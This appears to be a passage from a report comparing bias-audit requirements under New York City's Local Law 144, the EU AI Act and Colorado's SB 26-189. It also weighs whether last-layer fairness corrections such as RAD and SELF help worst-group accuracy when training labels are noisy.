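
If developers do not audit their models voluntarily, the law could require it. The table compares three prominent laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Must someone measure the finished model by group? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for hiring and promotion tools, by race and gender | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
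| EU AI Act | Partly, through the documentation of high-risk systems | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, it mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### New York City's bias audits

According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

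This law does require a measurement of the tool itself, but according to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits test only for disparate impact by race and gender. Like demographic parity, this measure compares selection rates and ignores whether the people selected are qualified. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 200 of each are qualified. A tool selects exactly the 200 qualified men but picks 200 women at random, of whom about 40 are qualified. Both selection rates are 20%, so the audit finds no disparity, although the tool selects all the qualified men and only about a fifth of the qualified women.

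Hiring tools can also pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study that Dunham (2026) reports on in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. This could happen when an audit pools results across jobs. If a tool favours one group for office jobs and another for warehouse jobs, the two differences can cancel out in the total.

Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or has ignored the law.

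Enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a technology supplier's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The auditors also made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, and the city routed only three correctly.

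Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Enforcement may also become stricter for other reasons. The law firm WilmerHale, in a November note to clients titled *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts that the department will act more aggressively in general, with more money and staff.

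Even full compliance with the law would not ensure that the model in use has been audited. A supplier can refit the last layer several times a year, so an audit that is recent enough for the law may predate the current last layer.

### The EU's rules on data and documentation

The EU AI Act's main duty to look for bias applies to the data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A provider might present a two-stage correction as one of these measures. But examining the data does not show how a particular model treats each group, since two heads fitted to the same data can differ greatly.

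The requirement closest to an audit is for technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this must include, where applicable, the system's accuracy for specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed test reports. A provider can hardly report accuracy by group without measuring it. However, the organisations that buy and use the system may not see the result, because the instructions for use have to give performance by group only "when appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 13* page. None of these provisions sets a minimum accuracy for any group.

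The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a new last layer would count as a significant change.

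The same regulation makes it easier to obtain the group labels that an audit needs. Its new Article 4a allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems had this permission under the Act. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. For these newly covered groups, the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

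The conditions are strict, and some fit poorly with repeated audits.

- The organisation must be unable to achieve its purpose with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties or give them access, which could make an outside audit difficult.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

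The third condition is a particular problem for corrected models, because a company that deletes its group labels after refitting a head will need new ones to check the next head. Under the first condition, a regulator might ask why a company needs group labels if a supplier advertises a correction that works without them. The company can answer that Article 4a covers detecting bias as well as correcting it, and that a two-stage correction does not measure any remaining bias.

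### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the original act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use high-risk systems, and required annual impact assessments and risk management programmes. Those assessments would have given companies a regular occasion to measure their models' performance by group.

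The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions" and eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, adds that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements. The remaining duties are to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company could apparently meet these duties without calculating its model's accuracy for any group.

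Even this law may not have much effect at first. In June 2026, LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement of both the old law and the new one until 14 days after it rules on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law. xAI did not have to file that request until the state had finished writing its detailed rules.

### Is an imperfect correction better than none?

Insisting on an audit before every correction could do harm too. A company without group labels might keep its original model, and on CelebA an uncorrected model misses more than half of the blond men. People use many safety measures that have no guarantee, and on benchmarks with correct labels, two-stage corrections have usually helped the worst group a great deal.

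A correction can still help when some labels are wrong. When Stromberg and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels on CelebA, RAD reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.8%. SELF fell to about 60% and stayed there with 30% flipped. Both results are well above the 48% that Oh and colleagues found for ordinary training with label noise on the same task.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that a correction either works as RAD did with clean labels, raising accuracy on blond men from 48% to 84%, or fails as it did with 20% of the labels flipped, lowering accuracy to zero. If the probability of failure is $q$, the expected change in percentage points is

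$$36\,(1-q) - 48\,q \;=\; 36 - 84\,q$$

This is positive when $q$ is below 43%, so a developer who could learn nothing more about the model should apply the correction unless failure was almost as likely as success.

But the developer usually can learn more, and severe failures take the fewest examples to detect. A model with 48% accuracy on blond men would misclassify all ten in only about one of every 700 random samples of ten, so ten photographs are enough to expose a collapse to zero. A company that cannot afford a full audit can still run this check. Smaller drops take more examples to detect. The class-balanced head that LaBonte and colleagues fitted for MultiNLI lowered worst-group accuracy by about four points, and a developer would probably need several hundred examples from the affected group to detect a drop of that size reliably.

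The expected gain also doesn't show which groups bear the risk. Failures may be most common where people have already treated a group unfairly, because biased past decisions leave that group with more wrong labels. In the Waterbirds tests, a small number of wrong labels did serious damage when they were all in the minority groups. In other cases, a correction helps one group and harms another, as in the two-attribute example. Women whom a hiring model rejects gain nothing when a correction helps blond men in a different application.

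A correction could also do harm by making a company less likely to test the model. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. If managers hear that a model has had a "fairness correction", they may stop asking for tests they would have demanded for the original. Nobody knows how often this happens, but developers can reduce the risk by describing the change literally, for example as "last layer refitted with new example weights, accuracy by group not yet measured".
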